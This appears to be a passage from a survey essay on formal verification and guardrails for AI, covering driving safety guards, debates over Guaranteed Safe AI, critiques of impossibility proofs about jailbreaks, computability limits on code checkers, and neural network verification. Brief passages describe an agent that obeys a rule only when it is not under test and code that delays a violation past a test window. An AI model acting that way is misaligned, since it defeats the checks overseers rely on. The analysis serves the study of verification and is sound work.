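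The success rates of seven learned driving systems were on average 22.8 percent lower on the changed routes. In one scenario, a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the way. The four strongest systems, including one with a laser scanner as well as cameras, scored around 100 on the familiar version and 0 on this one.

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested whether explicit rules would help by adding a guard to TFv6, a learned driving system, without retraining it. The guard checks each command against five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. The obstacle rule uses a version of the RSS stopping distance. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest permitted command.

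| Changed routes | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed successfully | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collision with a static object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

On the familiar routes, the success rate fell from 93.3 to 92.3 percent. The guard can only make the car more cautious, so it prevents collisions but causes delays, and the car ran out of time on more routes. The car's overall driving score, which penalises both collisions and delays, hardly changed on the unfamiliar routes.

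The results are encouraging, but differences in set-up may account for part of the gain, because Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded system themselves and took most of the unguarded scores from a public leaderboard. The fall in collisions with vehicles amounts to about four runs in 300, which could be due to chance.

The guard stopped the car in front of a printed wall because it also reads radar, which detects solid objects regardless of their appearance. But its other information, such as the types of objects nearby and the path the car plans to take, comes from the same neural network that proposes the command. If both the network and the radar miss a pedestrian, the rule about pedestrians won't trigger. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues state that their corrections are safe only if perception reports the hazard correctly. They didn't measure perception separately, so nobody knows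 how many of the remaining collisions came from hazards the car never detected.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested two systems with perfect perception by giving them the true positions of all objects from the CARLA simulator. A learned planner still lost a quarter of its combined score on the changed routes. A rule-based driver lost less than 2 percent, although Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to handle the new scenarios. They also warn that good results in CARLA don't establish that a system is safe on real roads.

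### Dickson's objections and the replies

A car's stopping distance depends on a few numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for proofs about much more complicated systems. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody will obtain strong proofs of this kind soon. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, answers him and other critics.

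Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in its software, but they didn't prove that it would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't crash the computer.

The reply is that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, it might establish that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. Similarly, "the car can brake at 3 m/s² or more" is true of both new and worn brakes, so a proof that starts from it covers both. This answers the claim that an incomplete model is useless, but it doesn't show how to find sound models of complicated things. The post's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose engineers modelled the soft rubber of the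 bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but as the post acknowledges, the model's error has no proven limit.

Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating an entire human body over several years, which is far beyond current science. The post proposes a narrower proof, in which a verifier checks each protein of a virus against each protein on the surface of human cells and rejects the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. The post concedes that this would also reject some useful gene therapies and that the full scheme is too hard for current tools. The check also misses other routes to harm, such as inserting a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which Dickson mentions.

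Omohundro suggests an easier method in a comment on the post. A biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe, and DNA synthesisers would make nothing else. Engineers could prove that a machine makes only listed sequences, and they wouldn't need to model any biology to do so. But the proof wouldn't show that the board had judged the sequences correctly, and researchers would have to wait for approval of every new sequence. Dickson's objection therefore rules out proving that a sequence is harmless, at least for now, but not proving that a machine makes only approved sequences.

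Dickson also doubts that anyone can measure the starting state of a complex system well enough. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. According to the reply, limits on the starting values are often enough, and the following-distance rule needs only a lower limit on the front car's speed. This works as long as small uncertainties stay small, but in a chaotic system such as the weather, they grow until the model can rule out almost nothing. The two sides are closer on this point than they seem, because the post recommends the approach for power grids and supply chains, but not for problems that depend on what individual people do.

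The dispute over estimates and guarantees is partly about what "guarantee" means. Dickson would accept formal models as a source of rough failure rates, but thinks that advocates promise a rate of zero. The post replies that a proven upper limit of, say, 1 percent is also a guarantee. That is correct, but somebody has to supply the model's probabilities, which may be estimates.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, another defence of proof, proposes to build a car on verified basic software, prove that it follows the RSS rules, and add measured failure rates for the sensors. The resulting limit on risk holds only if its assumptions about physics, other people's behaviour and those failure rates are correct. The post treats hardware reliability as a solved problem, apart from deliberate attacks. But a camera can work perfectly while the network that interprets its image mistakes a printed wall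 for a road. That network's failure rate is measured in tests and may change after a shift, so the limit on the car's risk can't be more reliable than those tests.

Even a correct proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the wires and transistors in front of her match those in the proof. The defenders propose tying the proof cryptographically to a particular system and using tamper-resistant hardware. That could work well for software, which doesn't wear out, but a digital signature won't reveal physical wear, such as a car's brakes losing a quarter of their power.

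Finally, Dickson expects AI to help with proofs sooner than with the models and specifications those proofs require. The post cites AI assistants for programmers and predicts similar ones for people who write formal models. Its strongest figure is a rise in success rates on a formal mathematics benchmark from 26 to 63 percent in a year. This is evidence of progress in proving theorems, which Dickson had already granted, and it leaves his point about modelling largely unanswered.

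His doubts about scope also remain. The post agrees that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. One commenter, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about advanced AI in general when arguing that they are necessary. A verified power grid would still be valuable, because it would give a hostile AI or a criminal less to attack.

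### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to assume the worst. If the car's software always assumed brakes of 3 m/s², the car would keep a gap of 119 m, and worn brakes would no longer matter unless they fell below 3 m/s². But a lane of 5 m cars travelling at 30 m/s carries about 1,280 cars an hour with 79 m gaps and only 870 with 119 m gaps. Allowing for ice as well would require gaps of hundreds of metres, which other drivers would hardly tolerate when the road was dry.

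Koopman and colleagues therefore want to divide driving conditions into many small categories, such as "flat, dry motorway" and "icy hill". Engineers would prove a safe distance for each, using the worst values within that category, and the car would switch between them. In near-freezing weather it could switch to the icy category before it reached a bridge. However, the car must then identify the category correctly. If it treats an icy road as dry, it relies on a proof that is valid but doesn't apply to that road.

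*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a neural network that classifies the road surface as dry, wet or snowy from front-camera images. The software then adjusts the car's limits on braking, steering and following distance to match. In simulation, the car completed every trial. But the network has no category for ice, and it updates its classification only every two seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 60 m. A formal model still limits the car's movements, but an error in the neural network can now make that model wrong.

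Engineers can also have the system check its assumptions as it runs. A car could brake occasionally on an empty road, measure how quickly it slows down, and widen its following distance if the result is below 4 m/s². A more general monitor compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings and raises an alarm when they diverge. Assumptions about computers need the same checks. In 2026, several AI laboratories found that their test environments were less isolated from outside systems than they had assumed, so a safety argument that relied on that isolation would have failed.

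A monitor checks the premises that a proof assumes, so it doesn't duplicate the proof. The sceptical commenter likes the idea of monitoring but calls it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a proof's guarantee depends on its premises.

Monitors also have limits. Gentle braking doesn't reveal how hard a car could brake in an emergency, and testing that regularly would be unpleasant and risky. Yang and colleagues note that methods based on wheel slip detect a slippery surface only once the car is on it, when the gap may already be too short. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* acknowledges that a monitor simpler than the perception system it checks can detect only some of that system's errors. A sensitive monitor will also raise false alarms.

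Another option is to plan for several possible worlds at once. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version of RSS that does this for uncertain perception. Suppose the perception system is 99 percent confident that the car ahead is travelling between 27 and 33 m/s. The rear car plans for 27 m/s and keeps a gap of about 90 m, which is enough with a probability of at least 99 percent. That is far too low for a car that makes such decisions all day, and higher confidence requires planning for a wider range of speeds and keeping a longer gap. The confidence must also be accurate, and if it comes from a neural network, it can become too high after a shift, as a guardrail's scores can.

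The last remedy is a safe fallback, such as the backup controller in the simplex architecture. In one version, the software verifies only that the backup could still rescue the car two steps from now. This answers Dickson's objection that guarantees will cover only short periods, because a short period is enough if the backup can always take over in time.

But the backup relies on the same brakes. If its designers also assumed braking at 4 m/s², the handover on a car with worn brakes would come up to 40 m too late. The backup's proof therefore has to start from weaker assumptions than the main controller's, which makes the backup intervene earlier and more often. The backup also needs somewhere safe to go. The Fail2Drive guard could stop the car when the planned route led into oncoming traffic, but it couldn't plan a better route, so the car waited until its time ran out.

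## What no finite set of rules can decide

Engineers can correct a wrong assumption about a car's brakes by measuring them again. Several recent papers claim limits that better measurements or computers could not remove, because they follow from logic alone. NIST made the boldest claim, announcing in June 2026 that there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules. A theorem to that effect would be a problem for every position in this debate, because it would apply to both proved and neural guardrails.

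### What Vassilev's theorem proves

The announcement relies on a proof by Vassilev, which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. It adapts a result from 1974, in which Gregory Chaitin showed that a formal system can't prove, beyond a certain point, that particular strings of symbols are hard to compress. The argument in the preprint goes like this:

1. A policy blocks a set of prompts, Γ. The set is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence about the weather.
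2. Pick a number *n*. For a prompt *x* in Γ, let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
3. *T* is true for infinitely many prompts in Γ, since only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt.
4. Now write a program that searches through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs. As soon as it finds a prompt with a valid proof of *T*, it outputs that prompt and stops.
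5. This search program is short. Only *n* varies, and writing *n* down takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
6. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. So the search never succeeds, and *T* has no proof for any prompt in Γ.

*T* is a statement about compression. A tiny program can print the letter *a* a million times, but a million random letters usually need a program about as long as the text itself. Many texts can't be printed by any program shorter than *n* letters, but when *n* is large, a fixed proof system can't prove this about any particular text.

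Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. *T* has nothing to do with whether *x* is harmful or whether a guardrail stops it. Every prompt in the proof comes from Γ, so the policy already blocks it. The checker fails only to prove that a blocked prompt is hard to compress, and a guardrail doesn't need that proof to block the prompt. These objections come from checking the proof, not from a published critique.

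If a guardrail blocks every prompt, Γ contains all possible strings and each step of the proof still works, so the theorem can't imply that some prompt gets through. Such a guardrail would be useless, but the proof doesn't assume that the guardrail is useful, and some useful ones are counterexamples too. For example, a shop's chatbot could accept only ten questions from a fixed menu. The theorem would apply because the chatbot would block infinitely many prompts, but it would also block anything else an attacker typed.

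To state that an attack succeeds, a proof needs a set of harmful prompts, a set of blocked prompts, and a harmful prompt that isn't blocked. Vassilev uses Γ for both sets. The search program in step 4 goes through every prompt in Γ up to a given length, so it must be able to determine which prompts belong to Γ. If Γ were the set of all harmful prompts, a guardrail could use the same routine to block every one of them.

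Changing *T* to "*x* is harmful" wouldn't fix the argument, because the contradiction in step 6 depends on *T* being about the length of programs.

### The version for real systems

Real systems limit the length of a prompt, so Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for a finite set of prompts. In one of the proof's two cases, programs of at most *n* bits can output all the blocked prompts. *T* is then false for each of them, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never confirms *T*. But the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker can't confirm, and a checker that doesn't confirm a false one is working correctly.

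In the other case, *T* is true for some prompt, and the proof works by increasing *n* until the search program is much shorter than *n*. A limit on prompt length also limits how far *n* can increase. A window of a million tokens, at four characters each, holds about 32 million bits. A program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it, so once *n* is slightly above 32 million, *T* is false for every prompt that fits in the window.

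For values of *n* below that, the argument works only against checkers of moderate size, although the theorem is stated for "any checker". Only finitely many statements of this form are true, so a checker could in principle contain a table of them all. The search program would have to include the table and would no longer be short.

A limit on prompt length also means that a perfect guardrail exists in principle, namely a list of every harmful prompt within that limit. Nobody could write this list out, but the theorem was supposed to establish a more fundamental obstacle than this practical one.

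None of this makes existing guardrails stronger. The AI Security Institute's record of successful jailbreaks supports NIST's practical advice much better than the theorem does. Vassilev's broader conclusion, that there are truths no AI system can prove, is Chaitin's theorem with the AI system as the checker. It holds for an idealised system that never proves anything false.

### Complicated cases that are easy to check

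A related proof has a similar gap. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), a single-author preprint that credits Vassilev as its inspiration, represents each complete interaction with an AI system as a string *x* containing an input, the system's output and the policy. *P*(*x*) means that the output complies with the policy. *K*(*x*), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of *x*, is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*.

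Hasan assumes that compliant interactions are common enough that some are very complex. He uses the same kind of search argument as Chaitin to prove that, for large *n*, no fixed and sound proof system can prove "*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*" for any *x*. He infers from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity.

But a verifier only has to establish *P*(*x*), while the theorem concerns *P*(*x*) together with a statement about complexity. Suppose a customer requests a $300 refund and pastes a million random characters into the comment field. Nobody can prove how complex this request is, but the shop's gateway can still check that 300 is less than 500. It can do the same for every other request under the cap, whatever the comment contains, so Hasan's conclusion is false for this policy.

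As a remedy, Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This can save a verifier a long search, but it wouldn't help if his conclusion were true. He defines certification as the existence of a proof that the verifier accepts, so an interaction that the verifier can't certify would have no proof to attach.

### Solve this puzzle, then open the safe

Some policies are impossible to check completely, and one of them comes up routinely when agents write code. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) is a single-author preprint that builds on classical results in computability. It considers a gatekeeper who reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether it may run. A program must never "open the safe", which stands for any forbidden operation. For each approval, the gatekeeper needs a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence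 that a mechanical procedure can check.

The difficulty comes from programs of the form "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". One such program goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true. It would pass any test that anyone could run today, because there is no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but certifying that it is safe would amount to proving the conjecture.

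An unsolved problem might be solved one day, so the general result needs a different argument. Suppose every safe program had a certificate and no unsafe program did.

1. Take any program *M*, and write a new program that runs *M* internally and opens the safe if *M* ever stops.
2. Start two searches side by side. One runs *M* and waits for it to stop. The other goes through all possible certificates for the new program.
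3. If *M* stops, running it will reveal that. If *M* never stops, the new program is safe, so the other search will eventually find its certificate.
4. Either way, one of the searches ends, and its result shows whether *M* stops.

No set of certificates can cover all safe programs and only those, because it would provide a general method for predicting whether a program ever stops. Turing proved that no such method exists. If there were one, someone could write a program that applies it to its own code and then does the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs for ever". The prediction would be wrong in both cases.

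Pérez-Acle takes the first of these steps from a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues on whether people could contain a superintelligence. Nayebi uses the same fact about halting to show that no program can check every possible agent after an attack.

### What a finite record can settle

The gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it, but may never be able to confirm that a program is safe this way. If a program opens the safe at step 912, the number 912 is a certificate of the violation, which anyone can check by running the program for 912 steps. Every unsafe program has such a certificate. But a program that has run for a million steps without touching the safe may still open it at the next step.

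For two other rules that Pérez-Acle considers, evidence can't cover either side.

| Rule | Can evidence establish every violation? | Can evidence establish every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Give every customer an answer eventually | No | No |
| Don't open the safe in the first *T* steps | Yes | Yes, by running the program for *T* steps |

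A finite record can't establish that two reports are the same, because reports that agree so far may differ later. If one report lacks a line that appears in the other, the program may have leaked the secret or may just be slow. A customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer, and even if everyone so far has had one, the next might wait forever.

The general theorem is that certificates can cover a class of programs exactly when a finite record of visible events settles, for good, that a program belongs to it. Unless a rule about visible behaviour permits everything or forbids everything, it cannot meet this condition for both the programs it permits and the programs it forbids. Any such rule must either permit or forbid a program that never does anything visible. Another program can also do nothing visible while it works on a puzzle, then behave in a way that reverses the rule's verdict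 once it finds a solution.

Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who want certificates to require something that a program visibly does, such as calling an audit function before it writes any data. The shop might require its agent to obtain a manager's approval before the first payment, and a record of the approval would be enough to show that the agent had complied. But this rule is weaker than "never pay without approval", because an agent that obtained approval once could make every later payment without it.

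### The safe program that a rulebook leaves out

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, which is forbidden, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. If the rulebook is sound, then, no such certificate exists, the search never ends, the safe stays shut, and the program is safe without a certificate.

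If the procedure that checks the certificates is *n* bits long, the program is *n* bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was between 938 and 949 characters longer than its rulebook.

Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can see that the omitted program is safe, and could add it as a special case. But someone could then use the same method to construct another safe program that the enlarged rulebook omits. A sound rulebook always omits infinitely many safe programs.

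This is an incompleteness result for guardrails, but its consequence is the opposite of the one NIST announced. The program that falls outside the rules is harmless, so the gatekeeper fails by refusing it needlessly rather than by letting an attacker in.

It also limits one of Tegmark and Omohundro's arguments for proof, that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated. They were discussing computers with a finite number of states, whereas the omitted program needs unlimited time and memory. That program never violates the property, even though its rulebook provides no certificate for it.

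### What a time limit costs

Real programs don't run for ever. If the rule covers only the first *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for *T* steps and see whether it breaks the rule. No checker that is always right can reach a verdict sooner on every program by reading the code instead.

The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on its own code, opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted", and stops without opening it if the verdict is "forbidden". Any verdict that arrives well before step *T* is wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore spend close to *T* steps on this one, up to a constant factor. The program is still small, since a limit of a billion steps takes only 30 bits to write down.

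Pérez-Acle tried this with eight checkers and eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time limit was right every time. Each of the other seven was wrong every time about the program written to defeat it. One of these seven ran programs for half the limit, and another searched the code for the forbidden operation.

The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much either. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it hasn't opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps, it has started to repeat itself and will never open it. But a checker that is always right may need about that many steps, which is too many to run even for a memory of a few hundred bits.

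A neural guardrail that classifies code in a second or two must therefore be wrong about some programs that run for longer, unless it sometimes returns no verdict. Retraining can correct particular mistakes but can't remove them all. The theorem doesn't show how common these mistakes are.

The gatekeeper can avoid prediction by letting the program run and blocking the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. This takes about as much computation as a perfect check in advance would in the worst case. The shop's refund gateway already works this way, comparing each refund with the limit when the request arrives. Hong and colleagues' rules for tool calls mostly avoid the halting problem for the same reason.

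### Random programs and hostile ones

Worst-case theorems don't show how often ordinary programs cause trouble. To find out, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested them for different numbers of steps. About 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent, a 16-step test missed 2.9 percent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any length.

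The test for leaked secrets didn't improve in the same way. However long it ran beyond 64 steps, it wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of the compliant programs, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle examined the programs rejected after 1,024 and 4,096 steps. All of them published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

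These results make short tests look better than they are, for two reasons. Pérez-Acle left out the programs whose true status he couldn't establish, which probably include the hardest ones. Random instructions also don't represent the code an AI assistant writes well, let alone an attack. A hostile programmer can delay the violation until after the test ends. One of Pérez-Acle's templates counts down from a number *d* and acts at step 2*d* + 3, so with *d* = 1,000 it passes a 2,000-step test.

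### Cases that look the same

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can read the whole program and still fail, because the necessary computation may never end. A guardrail can also fail because it lacks information that a faster computer or a better algorithm can't supply.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* illustrates this with an agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent has checked her draft and is about to mark it as ready. The draft may be unchanged since the check, or Oma may have just edited a field without anything recording the edit. If the guardrail consults only the readiness service, which returns the same response in both cases, it must either approve both or refuse both. Approving both is unsound, while refusing both is sound but blocks Oma's draft even when it is good. A second service that reports edits would let the guardrail distinguish the cases.

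The paper proves that a guardrail can be both sound and complete exactly when any two worlds it cannot distinguish require the same verdict. It also proves that adding to the list of possible worlds can make the best sound guardrail stricter but never more permissive. Dalrymple and colleagues face this trade-off when they enlarge a world model to allow for what they don't know.

Choosing what the guardrail should observe is itself hard. Given a table of what each service would report in each possible world, deciding whether some set of *k* services is enough is NP-complete. No known method solves all large problems of this type quickly. The result holds even if every service can report only yes or no and only one world is unacceptable.

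This limit applies to all four positions, and would apply to a human reviewer too. Two customers may send the same message about a torn coat when only one is telling the truth, just as a historian and a thief may ask the same question about bank encryption. A statistical guarantee can still bound how often the shop gets such cases wrong, but it can't identify which customer lied.

A similar problem arises when testers try to infer an agent's rules from its behaviour. Pérez-Acle cites a 2026 preprint by Santos-Grueiro, *On the limits of behavioral alignment*, for the point that the results of a finite set of tests may fit several hypotheses about the norms an agent follows. For example, an agent that follows the rule "never refund more than $500" would produce the same test results as one that follows "never refund more than $500 during a test". Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same worry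 about systems that recognise a test.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

For certain policies, the valid results rule out a guardrail that is both sound and complete, as Amer and colleagues also found for filters on language models. None of the results rules out a guardrail that is sound but incomplete. Its practical value depends on how many safe programs it can approve.

Pérez-Acle suggests starting from the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to approve. Let *O* be the set of those programs and *P* the set of all safe ones. The gatekeeper needs a set *A* that includes everything in *O* and nothing outside *P*:

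*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict and meets both demands exists exactly when some *A* of this kind has a membership test that always finishes. This follows almost immediately because the programs that a gatekeeper approves are themselves such a set. The theorem is useful mainly because it separates what a gatekeeper must approve from what it may approve. The shop cannot keep a promise to run every safe program, but a simple check of the text is enough to keep a promise to run programs that load a number and return it.

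Several systems already make this trade-off. The eBPF verifier in Linux accepts an extension to the operating system's core only if it can prove the extension safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Proof-carrying code, on which Tegmark and Omohundro build, does the same. Programmers whose code is rejected can often rewrite it in a simpler form.

Sound methods vary a great deal in how many safe programs they refuse. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small test language, and sound methods reached a verdict on the safety of 98.2 percent, with no mistakes. A cruder approach, which approves only programs that contain no forbidden operation, did worse on a set of small abstract machines. It approved 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 percent of those with five. These results do not predict how many of an AI assistant's useful programs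 a sound gatekeeper would refuse.

Dalrymple and colleagues can accept all of this, because their design already allows for the verifier failing to find a proof. But they couldn't promise that every safe AI system will eventually receive a certificate. The theorems are a bigger problem for guardrails that approve whatever they haven't yet found to be harmful. However long such a guardrail checks programs, some of those it approves could still do harm later. Developers who test and update their filters don't usually claim otherwise, but they can't expect any number of updates to produce a code filter that is always right.

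### Languages in which every program stops

Another way to avoid the halting problem is to use a language in which every program stops. Cedar limits what its users can express for a similar purpose. Pérez-Acle, Melo and colleagues (2025) study restricted AI architectures with fixed-length inputs, for which exact evaluation is possible.

Even when a program is guaranteed to stop on every input, a gatekeeper can't always decide whether it follows a rule. If the rule concerns one or two runs, the gatekeeper can wait for them to finish, but a rule may cover infinitely many inputs. Take any program *M*, and write another that receives a number *k*, runs *M* for *k* steps, and outputs 1 if *M* has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. The new program stops on every input. It follows the rule "always output 0" exactly when *M* never stops, so a gatekeeper that could always decide whether such programs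 follow this rule would again solve the halting problem.

Fixing the input length also removes this difficulty, because there are then only finitely many inputs and a checker could try each one. But even 300-bit inputs would require 2³⁰⁰ runs, so to verify such a system in practice, engineers need proofs that cover enormous numbers of inputs at once.

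## How far verification reaches into neural networks and large software

Existing tools can prove a property of a small neural network for a whole range of inputs, but they can't yet handle large language models. Progress has been faster with ordinary software, where AI systems now write the proofs.

### Propagating bounds

A network multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple function, and repeats this layer by layer. One common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a tiny network that computes

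*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂),

where *x*₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6. *Interval arithmetic* carries these ranges through the network in place of single numbers.

1. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them.
3. Therefore *y* is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

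This proves that *y* is above 0.5 for all the infinitely many inputs in the range. It doesn't prove that *y* is above 0.7, although that is also true. Since both ReLUs receive positive numbers, *y* equals (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂), or 2*x*₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The bound of 0.6 is too low because it combines the smallest sum, which needs *x*₁ = 0.9, with the largest difference, which needs *x*₁ = 1.1, and *x*₁ can't be both at once. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, and in a deep network this looseness can build up until the bounds allow almost any output.

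Better tools keep a linear formula for each unit, so *x*₁ cancels and they find the exact range in this example. They still lose precision when a ReLU's input *z* could be either positive or negative. If *z* is between −1 and 1, they enclose the bent graph of ReLU between straight lines. The upper line is (*z* + 1)/2, which allows an output of 0.5 at *z* = 0, where ReLU gives 0.

### Searching case by case

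A tool can recover the lost precision by splitting each uncertain ReLU into two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it is negative. Once the tool has fixed a case for every ReLU, the network is linear and its exact range is easy to compute. But *k* uncertain ReLUs give up to 2ᵏ combinations. Each network in ACAS Xu, a standard set of test networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

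*Branch and bound* avoids checking most combinations of ReLU states individually. The tool first computes bounds for a large group of combinations together. If the bounds prove the property, it discards the group. Otherwise, it splits the group by whether one more ReLU is active or inactive. The original ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

No known method is fast for every network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a set of test problems that shows why. Each encodes a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or *c*", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A unit that computes ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) gives 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise, so one unit detects one broken clause. Two more units for each variable rule out values between 0 and 1. The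 network can reach a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that quickly verified every such network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle. These puzzles are NP-complete, as is the problem of choosing what a guardrail should observe.

### What the tools can prove

The 2025 competition ranked seven tools. The table shows some of the networks and properties they faced.

| What the network does | Parameters | What the tool has to prove |
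|---|---|---|
| Classifies short texts | 4,000 | Every point in a box around known rewordings gets the same label |
| Advises aircraft how to turn | 13,000 | Set rules about the advice hold over ranges of flight conditions |
| Classifies small images (a vision transformer) | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Violations of the grid's limits stay within a tolerance |
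| Classifies photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. On the regular benchmarks it settled 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. That total depends heavily on small networks, since text classifiers with 4,000 parameters supplied 1,080 of the problems. α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600, but scores are relative to the best result any tool achieved, so a nearly perfect score doesn't mean it solved nearly all the problems.

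Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially hard to verify. That benchmark uses transformers cut down to two or three layers. They label only about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly, and a proof that a label won't change doesn't show that the label is correct. For comparison, LlamaGuard-3-1B, one of the smaller guardrails in Young's tests, has about 13,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these transformers and seven times as many as VGG-16.

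The verification tools can also be wrong. Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they also counted inputs that fell short of a violation by less than a millionth, the number of incorrect results rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, which came second, and stayed at zero for the winner. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

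One entrant, NNV, used conformal prediction for some problems. This copes better with large networks, but it gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Proofs that use a network's structure

Anyone who notices that the tiny network computes 2*x*₂ can prove its exact range in one line. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI tools will do the same for large networks.

Some networks are built with a structure that makes verification easier. The competition includes "two-level lattice" networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs and one output, and researchers have written fast algorithms specifically for them. Developers don't build language models this way, so someone would first have to work out what the trained model computes.

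Engineers can also train a network to supply part of the proof. For a system that steers a machine, they train a second network to mark a set of states as safe, and a verifier then checks that the system can never leave that set. Because the verifier rules out errors in the learned set, the proof can use induction, which was not possible with the learned guardrail ReGuard. The competition has nine control tasks of this kind, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each has two to six state variables, far fewer than an agent that reads web pages would need.

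### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* works for much larger networks because it only requires running them. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each input value, and let *p* be the probability of the most common answer. If *p* is above one half, that answer stays the same for every change to the input of length less than

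σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below with probability *p*. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16.

Changing the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, all the inputs with a different answer lie beyond a flat boundary, and the cloud moves straight towards it. The cloud's centre starts σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*) away from this boundary. Until the centre crosses it, more than half the cloud stays on the original side, so the most common answer doesn't change.

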